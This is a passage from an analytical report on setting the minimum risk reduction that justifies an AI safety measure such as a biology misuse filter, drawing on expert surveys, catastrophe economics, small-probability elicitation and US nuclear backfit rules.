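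The package therefore lowers the median estimate by 0.85 percentage points, or 68 percent of the risk. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, this would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher because the question was about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4 percent soon after the 1.5 percent from the virology scenario. Subtracting 0.4 from 1.5 gives a reduction of 1.1 points, or 73 percent, but the two figures come from different scenarios.

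At $10 million a life, 850 deaths a year amount to $8.5 billion. If the forecasts are right, the package would be worth adopting at any total yearly cost up to at least that amount, counting everyone who pays for it. This applies only if AI has made the virus that easy to produce. If there were a one in five chance of that, and the safeguards did nothing otherwise, the package would break even at $1.7 billion a year.

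But these figures are forecasts of what the safeguards would achieve, not the minimum reductions that would justify adopting them. Two experts who both expect a fall of 0.85 points could set very different minimums. One might accept the same safeguards for a fall of 0.05 points, while the other might think that even 0.85 points can't justify forcing developers to keep their models closed, because independent researchers rely on open ones.

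The forecast also covers the package as a whole, so a developer can't tell from it how much each measure contributes. A developer can protect its own model against jailbreaks, but it can't make other companies screen orders for genetic material. If screening accounts for most of the 0.85 points, the jailbreak protections might add very little.

Subtracting one median from another can mislead as well. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5, 1.25 and 4 percent, and the risk with them at 0.4, 0.1 and 3.9 percent. The medians are 1.25 and 0.4 percent, the same as in the study, and they differ by 0.85 percentage points, but two of the three experts expect the safeguards to reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. To find the typical expected reduction, researchers have to calculate each expert's reduction and then take the median.

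Saeri and colleagues also asked for each estimate a second time, with the experts assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The average chance of a catastrophe fell for the worst risks, but it stayed above 10 percent for five of them and at 5 percent or more for all 24. It fell from 21.5 percent to 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6 percent to 7 percent for competition between developers. Both fell by about 10 percentage points, but the relative reduction was larger for competition, at more than half.

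The researchers acknowledge that these figures can't be used to choose a measure. They did not ask which mitigations will work or examine what mitigations cost. They deliberately kept their description of mitigation short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another an international treaty. The risks that started highest tended to fall furthest, but this could mean that experts think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them has already begun, or simply that a larger number has more room to fall.

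The phrase "cost-effective" is also a problem for setting a minimum, because it requires the experts to assume that the benefits of the mitigations justify their costs, which is what a minimum is supposed to test. A measure that reduced risk too little would not be cost-effective, so it would not be part of the scenario.

### Whether a measure would work or is desirable

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 specific measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical sectors and biological or other unconventional weapons. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting safety incidents would be effective, 62 to 87 percent agreed about independent audits before a model's release, and 51 to 84 percent agreed about input and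 output filtering, the measure closest to the biology filter. At least 91 percent thought each measure was technically feasible.

Experts can all agree that a measure is effective even if they expect it to reduce risk only slightly. Suppose every expert thinks incident reporting would remove 2 percent of a risk and counts that as effective, so agreement is 100 percent. Suppose also that half of them think a filter would remove 50 percent of the risk and the other half think it would remove nothing. Agreement on the filter is only 50 percent, but the average expected reduction is 25 percent. A developer that ranked the two measures by agreement would choose incident reporting, although its expected effect is less than a tenth of the filter's.

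The experts also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and nearly two thirds included independent audits. The limit of ten forced them to choose, but it ignored differences in cost. A cheap system for reporting incidents counts as one measure, just like a requirement to devote a large share of a company's staff and computing power to safety.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This keeps worries about enforcement out of the ratings. The experts might therefore have rated a voluntary audit by a firm the developer hired itself lower.

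Experts have been much less enthusiastic when asked about laws as they might work in practice. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 US experts assessed the desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three Delphi rounds. The experts were unsure about most of the measures and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising.

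Independent audits did well in one survey and mandatory audits did badly in another, but these results don't necessarily conflict. An expert could believe that audits would reduce the risk if a good regulator oversaw them, but that the US government won't set up such a regulator within ten years. An expert could also think audits work but cost too much. The panels also differed, since the RAND experts were all based in the US and 59 percent of Uuk and colleagues' experts were not. A developer can't infer a minimum risk reduction from a low desirability rating, because the rating could reflect a small expected benefit or a high cost.

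*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about how to set thresholds. It defined a threshold as a point above which additional mitigations are necessary. This definition covers capability thresholds and risk limits, but not how much a mitigation must reduce risk to justify adopting it.

Some of the answers are still relevant to setting a minimum. On a scale from −2 to 2, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set one (1.54). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). The statements they rated covered several ways to justify a risk threshold, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, people's preferences and the limits used in other industries,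 but they reached no consensus on how to justify specific thresholds. Thirty-two percent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. Some experts may therefore be reluctant to name a minimum.

### What support for a measure can reveal

It is tempting to treat support for a measure as evidence of a low minimum. Suppose an expert supports a filter whenever the reduction they expect from it is at least as large as their minimum. Seven experts out of ten support the filter. This could happen in very different ways:

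| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven supporters | expect 10%, require 5% | expect 20%, require 10% |
| Three opponents | expect 10%, require 20% | expect 5%, require 10% |
| Support before testing | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Support if tests show a 6% reduction | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The members of panel A disagree only about how much protection is enough, while those of panel B disagree only about how much the filter provides. If the developer knows only that support for the filter is 70 percent, it can't predict what will happen when the test results arrive. After the results, the developer should add the filter if it consulted panel A, but no one on panel B still supports the filter.

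People may also oppose the filter because they overestimate how many legitimate questions it refuses, or because they know the right figure but object more strongly than others do to turning away nurses and students.

Asking experts what reduction they expect from a measure would reveal a little about the minimum they require. A supporter who expects 20 percent must have a minimum of 20 percent or less, and an opponent who expects 5 percent must have a minimum above 5 percent. But each answer gives only one limit, which may be far from the person's actual minimum. Ratings of agreement or desirability don't give even one limit, because they don't include an expected reduction. A developer also can't combine the biology experts' forecast with the support for filtering that Uuk and colleagues found, because different people answered about different measures.

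A benefit-harm trade-off interview avoids the problem because the interviewer states both the risk reduction and the burdens. If someone accepts a 10 percent reduction but refuses a 5 percent one, their beliefs about how well real filters work should not affect that choice, provided they accept the premise.

### What a survey of minimums would need

The six studies asked for quite different things:

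| Study | Experts | What they estimated or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46, plus 22 superforecasters | Annual chance of a large epidemic, with and without safeguards |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Chance of each level of harm over five years, with and without unspecified mitigations |
| Murray and colleagues | 9 | Attackers, attempts, success rates and damage for one kind of cyberattack |
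| Uuk and colleagues | 76 | Agreement that a measure would effectively reduce a risk |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 | Desirability and feasibility of kinds of law and policy |
| Schuett and colleagues | 166 | Agreement with statements about how to set thresholds |

Few of these experts choose or build safety measures at AI companies. Only six of Uuk and colleagues' respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, although 17.2 percent of those invited did. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were mostly biologists and doctors. They are well placed to judge how hard it is to make a pathogen, but they may know little about how often a filter blocks ordinary questions.

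People in industry may also want different things from other experts. Schuett and colleagues asked whether a company should notify an independent public body when its AI exceeds a capability threshold. Respondents from the private sector agreed only slightly on average (0.5), while other respondents agreed more strongly (1.33). A survey on minimum risk reductions would therefore need enough people from both groups to report their answers separately.

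Experts' time is the main practical limit. Murray and colleagues put only one of their nine attack scenarios to a panel of human experts. They experimented with estimates from language models for all nine, partly because critics say that methods like theirs are hard to scale. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains why each scenario takes so long. Experts estimate every quantity at several levels of AI ability, and under the IDEA protocol they give four numbers for each estimate. Six quantities at three levels of ability, for example, would require 72 numbers in each round.

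Saeri and colleagues faced the same limit. They chose not to divide their 24 risks further because the experts couldn't have sustained the extra work over three rounds. They also let people skip risks outside their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 experts.

The questionnaire for the biology filter takes about seven questions to find one person's minimum for one measure. Covering all 27 of Uuk and colleagues' measures would therefore take about 189 questions per person. If each of their 76 experts answered questions on only three measures, each measure would get about eight answers, which is too few for a reliable median. It would be better to choose three measures that a developer is seriously considering and ask every expert about all three, which would take about 21 questions.

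The biorisk study would be a good starting point because it already has a specific harm, a period, a baseline and a list of safeguards. Researchers would have to add the burdens, such as the number of legitimate questions that jailbreak protections block and the cost of screening each order. They could then tell respondents that the annual risk is 12.5 in 1,000 and offer them reductions of different sizes, as in the filter questionnaire. The median forecasts imply that the package would lower the risk by 8.5 in 1,000. If the median minimum reduction were 3 in 1,000, the package could be less than half as effective as the experts expect and most would still accept it. If it were 10 in 1,000, most would refuse the package even though it removed two thirds of the risk.

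## How rare and catastrophic outcomes change the minimum

The misuse incident in the earlier examples did $10 billion of damage and had a 1 percent chance of occurring in a year. Some of the harms people fear from AI are much worse and probably much rarer. For example, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a life. A larger loss means that a smaller reduction in risk can justify adopting a measure, but a lower starting probability leaves less risk to remove.

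### Severity and rarity

A measure that costs $20 million a year breaks even against a $1 trillion loss if it lowers the annual chance of that loss by 2 in 100,000 ($20 million / $1 trillion). That is a hundredth of the reduction it would need against a $10 billion loss. If the annual chance without the measure is 1 in 1,000, the measure has to remove 2 percent of the risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, even removing all of the risk would recover only half of the measure's cost.

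| Loss | Minimum absolute reduction | Baseline 1 in 100 | Baseline 1 in 1,000 | Baseline 1 in 10,000 | Baseline 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 in 1,000 | 20% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| $1 trillion | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | impossible |
| $100 trillion | 2 in 10 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average loss, needs no separate rule for catastrophes. For a given cost, the relative minimum depends only on the baseline probability multiplied by the loss. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of losing $100 trillion both come to an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so the measure has to remove 2 percent of the risk in either case.

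### When the baseline is uncertain

Suppose the loss is $1 trillion and estimates of its baseline probability range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The absolute minimum is 2 in 100,000 for every estimate in that range, but the relative minimum rises from 0.2 percent to 20 percent as the baseline falls. If a developer's tests measure only a filter's relative effect, the minimum the filter must meet therefore varies by a factor of 100, depending on which estimate the developer uses.

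As with the treatment threshold, the disagreement may not affect the decision, because a filter that removes 10 percent of the risk is worth adding at any baseline risk above 2 in 10,000.

A developer that needs a single baseline should use the average of its estimates, weighted by how plausible each one is. If 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 200 and the relative minimum is 0.4 percent. A developer that instead chose 1 in 1,000, because it seems to be in the middle, would set the minimum five times too high. The high estimate accounts for nearly all of the expected loss, so it should largely determine the baseline.

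This works only if the filter removes the same share of the risk under either estimate. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if only amateurs attack, and the filter removes a tenth of that risk. If skilled groups also attack, the risk is 1 in 100, but the filter removes only a thousandth of it. In both cases the filter lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is half the minimum. A developer that compared the filter's average relative reduction, about 5 percent, with the 0.4 percent minimum would wrongly add the filter.

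### Aversion to very large losses

People buy insurance even though it costs them more on average than it pays out, because a dollar matters more to them after a disaster. Economists often describe this with relative risk aversion, η. In the usual model, an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to someone whose consumption is c, so when η is 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. At that η, losing a share φ of consumption hurts 1 / (1 − φ) times as much as it would if every lost dollar mattered as much as the first. That is twice as much for a loss of half and ten times as much for a loss of 90 percent.

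For a loss of 1 percent, though, the adjustment for risk aversion is only 1 percent. A $1 trillion loss is roughly 1 percent of a year's world output, so if everyone shared it in proportion to their income, risk aversion would hardly change the minimum. Risk aversion matters much more when a catastrophe ruins a small group or makes most of the world poor. The adjustment also doesn't directly account for deaths. Someone may think one event that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths, perhaps because a society could collapse, but that is a further value judgement.

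For larger losses, the value of eliminating a risk depends heavily on η. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) compare a bioterrorist attack with a climate catastrophe. They assume that the attack has about a 4 percent chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by about 3 percent, while the climate catastrophe has a 0.4 percent chance and would cut consumption by 20 percent. The attack's expected loss is about 50 percent higher. When η is 2, people would permanently give up nearly 5 percent of their consumption to eliminate either risk. When η is 4, they would give up 18 percent to eliminate the climate catastrophe but only 8 percent to eliminate the attack.

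Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are rough, and they regard η as a choice for policymakers rather than something with one correct value. A developer that wants to count very large losses more heavily should therefore state how much more, so that others can see how that choice affects the minimum.

### Irreversible harm

Another reason to treat catastrophes differently is that people can't recover from some of them. The estimated size of the loss should account for part of this. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an accident that does $10 billion of damage every year forever is a $200 billion loss, compared with $10 billion if the damage happens only once.

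Irreversibility also makes it more useful to learn about a danger early. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone could then copy to run the model. Publishing them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe. Three more months of testing would cost users $200 million and would find and fix the problem half the time. To justify that cost, the delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 2 in 10,000. It would lower it by 5 in 10,000, so the delay is worthwhile.

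Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it could withdraw the model as soon as problems appeared and so prevent 80 percent of such catastrophes. The baseline risk falls to 2 in 10,000. Testing removes half of that, so the delay now reduces the risk by only 1 in 10,000, which is below the unchanged minimum of 2 in 10,000. Because irreversibility is already counted in how much risk the delay removes, a developer that also lowered the minimum for it would count it twice.

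Caution can do irreversible harm too, as when patients die during the delay of a model that would have helped their doctors.

### Future generations and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. If a trillion people would otherwise have lived, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 quintillion. A $20 million measure would then break even if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by 2 in a trillion. A measure costing $20 trillion, a large part of a year's world output, would break even at 2 in a million.

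Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, say this argument overshoots because it supports not only more work on preventing catastrophes but also extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Many people also reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democratic government couldn't adopt such a policy and keep its voters' support. That is a good reason not to base public policy on the argument, though it doesn't show that future people don't matter.

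Their alternative is to count only the benefits that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recognises. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that the package lowers its chance over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

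1. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above $400 billion.

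About 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations weren't counted. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions conservative. If the package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

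Their figures also imply a minimum risk reduction. If each 0.1 percentage point of risk removed is worth $646 billion, a $400 billion package breaks even when it removes about 0.06 points. They put the baseline risk at 1.85 percent over the decade, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the package has to remove about 3 percent of that risk.

The weak point is the assumed effect. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, but they say they lack the room to defend that figure fully. Most of the money would go to pandemic protection. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and that work would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000 to justify its cost. If the risk from AI is about 1 percent over the decade, as Ord's estimate implies, the work has to remove only 0.15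 percent of it. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would need the work to remove 15 percent.

The case for preventing pandemics depends less on such guesses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. By the same reasoning, a $20 million filter would break even if it lowered the chance of such a pandemic by a little over 1 in a million. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

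### Fat tails

The calculations so far give the catastrophe a single size. In reality losses vary, and the worst ones may account for most of the expected loss. In this invented example, a catastrophe ten times as bad is only five times less likely:

| Loss | Chance in a year | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $20 million |
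| $1 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | $40 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 125,000 | $80 million |

If a developer counts losses only up to $1 trillion, the total expected loss is $70 million, so a $20 million measure that works equally well against all of these losses must remove at least 29 percent of the risk. If the developer also counts the $10 trillion catastrophe, the total rises to $150 million and the minimum falls to 13 percent. When probabilities fall this slowly as losses grow, the distribution has a "fat tail", and the minimum depends on the largest loss the developer counts.

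Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are hard to avoid. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If analysts knew its width, they could safely ignore the far extremes. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this gives a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but makes extreme outcomes far more likely. More data helps, but past experience includes few or no disasters, so it provides little evidence about how likely the worst ones are.

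Weitzman combines this with risk aversion. The poorer a catastrophe leaves people, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. In his model, as catastrophes get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means people should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

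In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck replies that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to be worth an unlimited amount. If that value has any upper bound, the case for giving up nearly everything disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem's conditions don't hold in many uncertain situations.

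These replies refute the infinite answer, but Weitzman had anticipated part of the objection. He sets a floor on consumption, below which people die, and derives it from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. With η at 2, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption if a life is worth 100 years of consumption, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000. The answer is then finite but may be very large, and it depends on a floor that nobody knows how to set. In a later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman makes the more modest claim that it is implausible that unlikely disasters have little influence on the analysis, which doesn't require anything to be infinite.

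Weitzman also says that the problem doesn't arise when people know in advance that the total damage is limited. That is probably true for a particular kind of bank fraud, but it may not be true for engineered pandemics or advanced AI that escapes human control. For measures against these, a developer should calculate the minimum with several limits on the worst loss and check whether the measure would help at all in the worst cases. A filter that stops only the $10 billion incidents in the table can save at most $10 million a year on average, so it isn't worth $20 million, however fat the tail is.

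### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck object to assessing catastrophes one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a later date unless people avert them. With η at 2, people would give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and later, to avert one while the other remained. They would give up 60 percent to avert both, rather than 80, because each further sacrifice hurts more.

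Suppose averting either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. People would pay 40 percent to avert one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered separately. But once they have paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, so they should stop there. The second catastrophe also raises the value of averting the first. If it didn't exist, people would expect to be richer later and would pay only 33 percent to avert the first.

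The same reasoning changes the minimum for a measure that removes only part of a risk. If eliminating a catastrophe is worth a share w of consumption, then with η at 2, removing a share r of its likelihood is worth

1 − 1 / (1 + r × w / (1 − w))

When eliminating the risk is worth 40 percent of consumption (w = 40 percent), halving its likelihood is worth 25 percent, which is more than half as much. A measure that costs 20 percent of consumption breaks even if it removes 37.5 percent of the risk, compared with the 50 percent that simple proportion would give.

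Martin and Pindyck also apply the full model to seven threats, including epidemics, bioterrorism and floods, using rough figures for each. When η is 2, the best plan averts bioterrorism. When η is 4, averting it is worth 7.9 percent of consumption and costs 3 percent, but the best plan leaves it out because people are already paying to avert four other catastrophes.

A $20 million filter is far too small for Martin and Pindyck's argument to apply. They accept the ordinary rule for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. Their argument does apply to Jones's proposals to spend several percent of GDP on AI safety, and to a long pause that costs as much. Anyone who sets a minimum for measures of that size should consider what else the same society is paying to prevent.

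### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

If a catastrophe would cost $10 quintillion, a claim that a measure lowers its probability by 2 in a trillion can justify spending $20 million on the measure. No test could detect an effect that small. Somebody else could claim, with equally good evidence, that the measure raises the probability by the same amount, perhaps because it drives dangerous users to a competitor's model. The developer could not tell which claim was right, so neither is a good reason to act.

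A developer that ignores every probability below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million, can overlook a much larger total risk. A thousand separate risks of slightly less than 1 in a million add up to almost 1 in 1,000, but the developer would ignore them all unless it assessed them together.

Developers should distinguish small probabilities from poorly supported ones. The chance of winning a lottery is tiny but easy to calculate. Suppose an analyst estimates that a $20 million measure lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in a million, which is five times the minimum reduction needed to justify the cost. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the analyst's reasoning is sound, and the measure does nothing if the reasoning is wrong, the expected reduction is 1 in 100 million, which is below the minimum. The developer also has to be more sceptical of more extreme claims, because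 otherwise people could get a measure past the minimum by imagining ever larger losses.

Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since their package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 per decade. People also often make the mistake of rounding a small risk down to zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments in which many people offered no money for insurance against an unlikely loss. It also reports that before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, firms in the industry thought such an accident so unlikely that they ignored the risk. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, a developer that treats an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 as zero ignores an expected loss of $100 million a year.

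### How people respond to small probabilities

A developer that asks practitioners for their minimum needs them to notice the difference between probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which people find hard. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether laypeople could tell which chemical plants were safer when given the probability of a serious accident and comparisons with other risks, such as death in a car accident. It concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities.

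Surveys that ask how much people would pay for safety have a related problem. For small risks, a reduction ten times as large should be worth nearly ten times as much, but people often offer only a little more for it. When a harm is frightening, they may focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider its likelihood. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests that the reductions in many surveys may be too small to mean anything to respondents.

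Expertise in AI may not solve this. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which machine learning researchers' forecasts changed implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly. Those questions were about forecasts rather than minimums, but the finding is a reason not to assume that technical people can handle small probabilities without help.

This insensitivity badly distorts minimums. Suppose a practitioner thinks cutting a risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth $20 million. Cutting it by 1 in 10,000 should then be worth about $200 million, but they say $40 million. If the filter costs $20 million, their minimum is 1 in 100,000. If the cost doubles to $40 million, their minimum rises to 1 in 10,000, which is ten times as large when it should only have doubled. In general, if the amount people would pay for a reduction r grows with r^a, their minimum grows with C^(1/a), where C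 is the cost. When a is 1, the minimum is proportional to the cost. In this example a is about 0.3, so even a small mistake about the cost changes the minimum a lot.

The distortion can lead people to accept reductions that are too small to matter, if they think of every small reduction as "some protection", or to refuse reductions that are well worth having, if they think of them all as "practically nothing".

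### Better ways to ask about rare harms

The easiest improvement is to write every probability as a frequency with the same denominator. Respondents can compare 100 in 100,000 with 2 in 100,000 more easily than 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 50,000. But this only makes the arithmetic easier, and few people have any intuition for an event that happens twice in 100,000 years.

A risk ladder, which lists more familiar risks in order of probability, may give people a point of comparison. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people apparently need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, which supports this approach. A ladder for a catastrophic AI risk could include a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, at about 1 in 100 a year, and an American's chance of dying on the road, which is about 1 in 8,000 a year according to Shulman and Thornley's figures.

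The road figure is the chance that one particular person dies, which amounts to about 41,000 deaths a year across the United States. A 1 in 8,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people averages 12.5 deaths a year. Comparing the epidemic with the road figure shows how likely the epidemic is, but not whether the risk is acceptable, so a respondent who reasons that "people still drive" has misused the comparison.

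The developer could also ask respondents to suppose that an attack takes place, and to say how many of every 100 attacks the filter would have to stop. That is much easier to think about than a reduction of 2 in 100,000, but respondents need to know how much the filter costs per attack. If attacks come once in 1,000 years and the filter costs $20 million a year, the developer pays $20 billion per attack. If an attack would cause a $1 trillion loss, the filter must stop 2 attacks in 100 to break even. Someone who weighed the attack against only one year's cost would set the minimum a thousand times too low. The question should therefore give the cost and the number of refused requests for the whole 1,000 years, although some respondents may find those totals as hard to grasp as the small probability.

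Consistency checks can show whether any of this has worked. A developer could describe the same harm and the same filter to all respondents, but tell half of them that the baseline risk is 100 in 100,000 and the other half that it is 1,000 in 100,000. Both groups should give about the same minimum absolute risk reduction. If both groups want to remove half of the risk, they are probably responding to the percentage and ignoring the baseline.

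When people fail these checks, it may be best not to ask them about small probabilities. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking about larger changes in risk instead, which a developer could adapt. Suppose a practitioner says that a filter must reduce the probability of an attack that kills 500 people by at least 4 in 1,000. The developer then asks how many such attacks would be as bad as one epidemic that kills 100,000. If the answer is 200, the minimum for the epidemic is 4 in 1,000 divided by 200, or 2 in 100,000, and the practitioner never had to consider a probability that small. Someone who thinks a single huge disaster is worse than many smaller ones with the same total deaths can give a higher number, such as 500, which lowers the minimum to 0.8 in 100,000. But people may be no better at comparing 500 deaths with 100,000 than at comparing small probabilities, so the developer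 should also ask about an epidemic that kills 10,000 and check that the answers are consistent.

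## Turning the minimum into a rule for adoption

Once a developer has set a minimum, someone has to apply it to a real filter, perhaps months later and close to a release date. A rule for adoption specifies in advance what that person must find out and what they must then do.

Suppose tests suggest that the biology filter would lower the yearly chance of a misuse incident from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The filter costs $20 million a year, including the cost of refusals, and an incident would do $10 billion of damage. A developer that requires a reduction of at least 0.2 percentage points would reject the filter. A developer that compared costs and benefits directly would also reject it, because it prevents only $10 million of expected damage a year. A developer with a risk limit of 0.5 percent would have to find better protection or hold the model back, because the risk is over the limit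 with or without the filter. Another developer might have promised safeguards for any model that can help a novice make a weapon. The filter is a safeguard, but the developer would still have to decide whether it is strong enough, because the promise doesn't specify that.

| Rule | What the developer has to know | What the rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum reduction | How much risk the measure removes | Whether to add the measure |
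| Cost test | The reduction, the measure's cost and the size of the harm | Whether to add the measure |
| Risk limit | The risk that remains with every measure in place | Whether to release the model |
| Capability trigger | What the model can do | When to start adding safeguards |

The minimum and the cost test agree here only because the minimum came from the break-even formula. If the filter's total cost fell to $8 million, it would pass the cost test, but a developer that had written "0.2 points" into its policy would still reject it. But a fixed minimum is much easier to apply, because nobody has to work out the costs of proposals that would hardly reduce the risk. American nuclear regulators use both a fixed minimum and a cost test.

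### Backfits at American nuclear plants

A backfit is a change to the design or procedures of an already licensed nuclear plant that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires through a new rule or a new reading of an old one. *Backfitting*, a regulation in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets the NRC require a backfit only if it finds that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

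The demand for a substantial increase in protection sets a minimum risk reduction without giving a number. It matters most for cheap changes that barely reduce risk. A $1,000 alteration that prevents $2,000 of expected harm passes a cost test, but the NRC can't impose it because the extra protection isn't substantial. Rejecting such changes can make sense because each one takes up the attention of plant staff, and a hundred trivial ones could make the plant harder to run safely. Before requiring a backfit, the NRC considers added complexity and its own workload, among other factors. In principle these burdens belong in the cost test, but they are hard to price, and a minimum is a rough way to allow for them.

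The NRC's guidelines for regulatory analysis, NUREG/BR-0058, set numerical thresholds for the first step, based on core-damage frequency, which is the chance in a year that a reactor's fuel overheats and suffers serious damage. Staff give priority to proposals that would lower this chance by more than about 1 in 10,000, and usually drop those that would lower it by less than about 1 in 100,000. Between these thresholds, the decision depends partly on how likely the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) is to fail in such an accident.

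Like any absolute minimum, these figures cannot be met when the baseline risk is low enough. No backfit can cut a reactor's core-damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 if that frequency is only 8 in a million, so the screen in effect treats that reactor as safe enough already.

Proposals that pass the screen go on to the cost test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backup pump lowers the core-damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 a year and that core damage would cost $20 billion on average. The pump prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year, or $8 million over the plant's remaining 20 years if we ignore discounting. If the pump costs $5 million, it passes. But the NRC also considers the cost of downtime. If installing the pump means shutting the plant for five days at $1 million a day, the total cost rises to $10 million and the pump fails. It passes again if the owner can install it during a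 shutdown already planned for refuelling.

If a plant needs a change to give the public "adequate protection", the NRC must require it whatever it costs, and neither the minimum nor the cost test applies. When two methods would both give adequate protection, the owner normally chooses between them, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account. The two tests also don't apply when a change brings a plant into line with its licence or existing rules, or when the NRC redefines what counts as adequate. In its 1990 backfitting guidelines, the NRC recognised three types of backfit: substantial improvements that justify their cost, compliance exceptions and adequate-protection exceptions.

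Adequate protection is therefore a kind of risk limit, although the regulation gives no figure for it. A regulator wanting to avoid a difficult cost analysis could be tempted to call every change necessary for adequate protection. The regulation's main safeguard against this is that the NRC must document its reasons.

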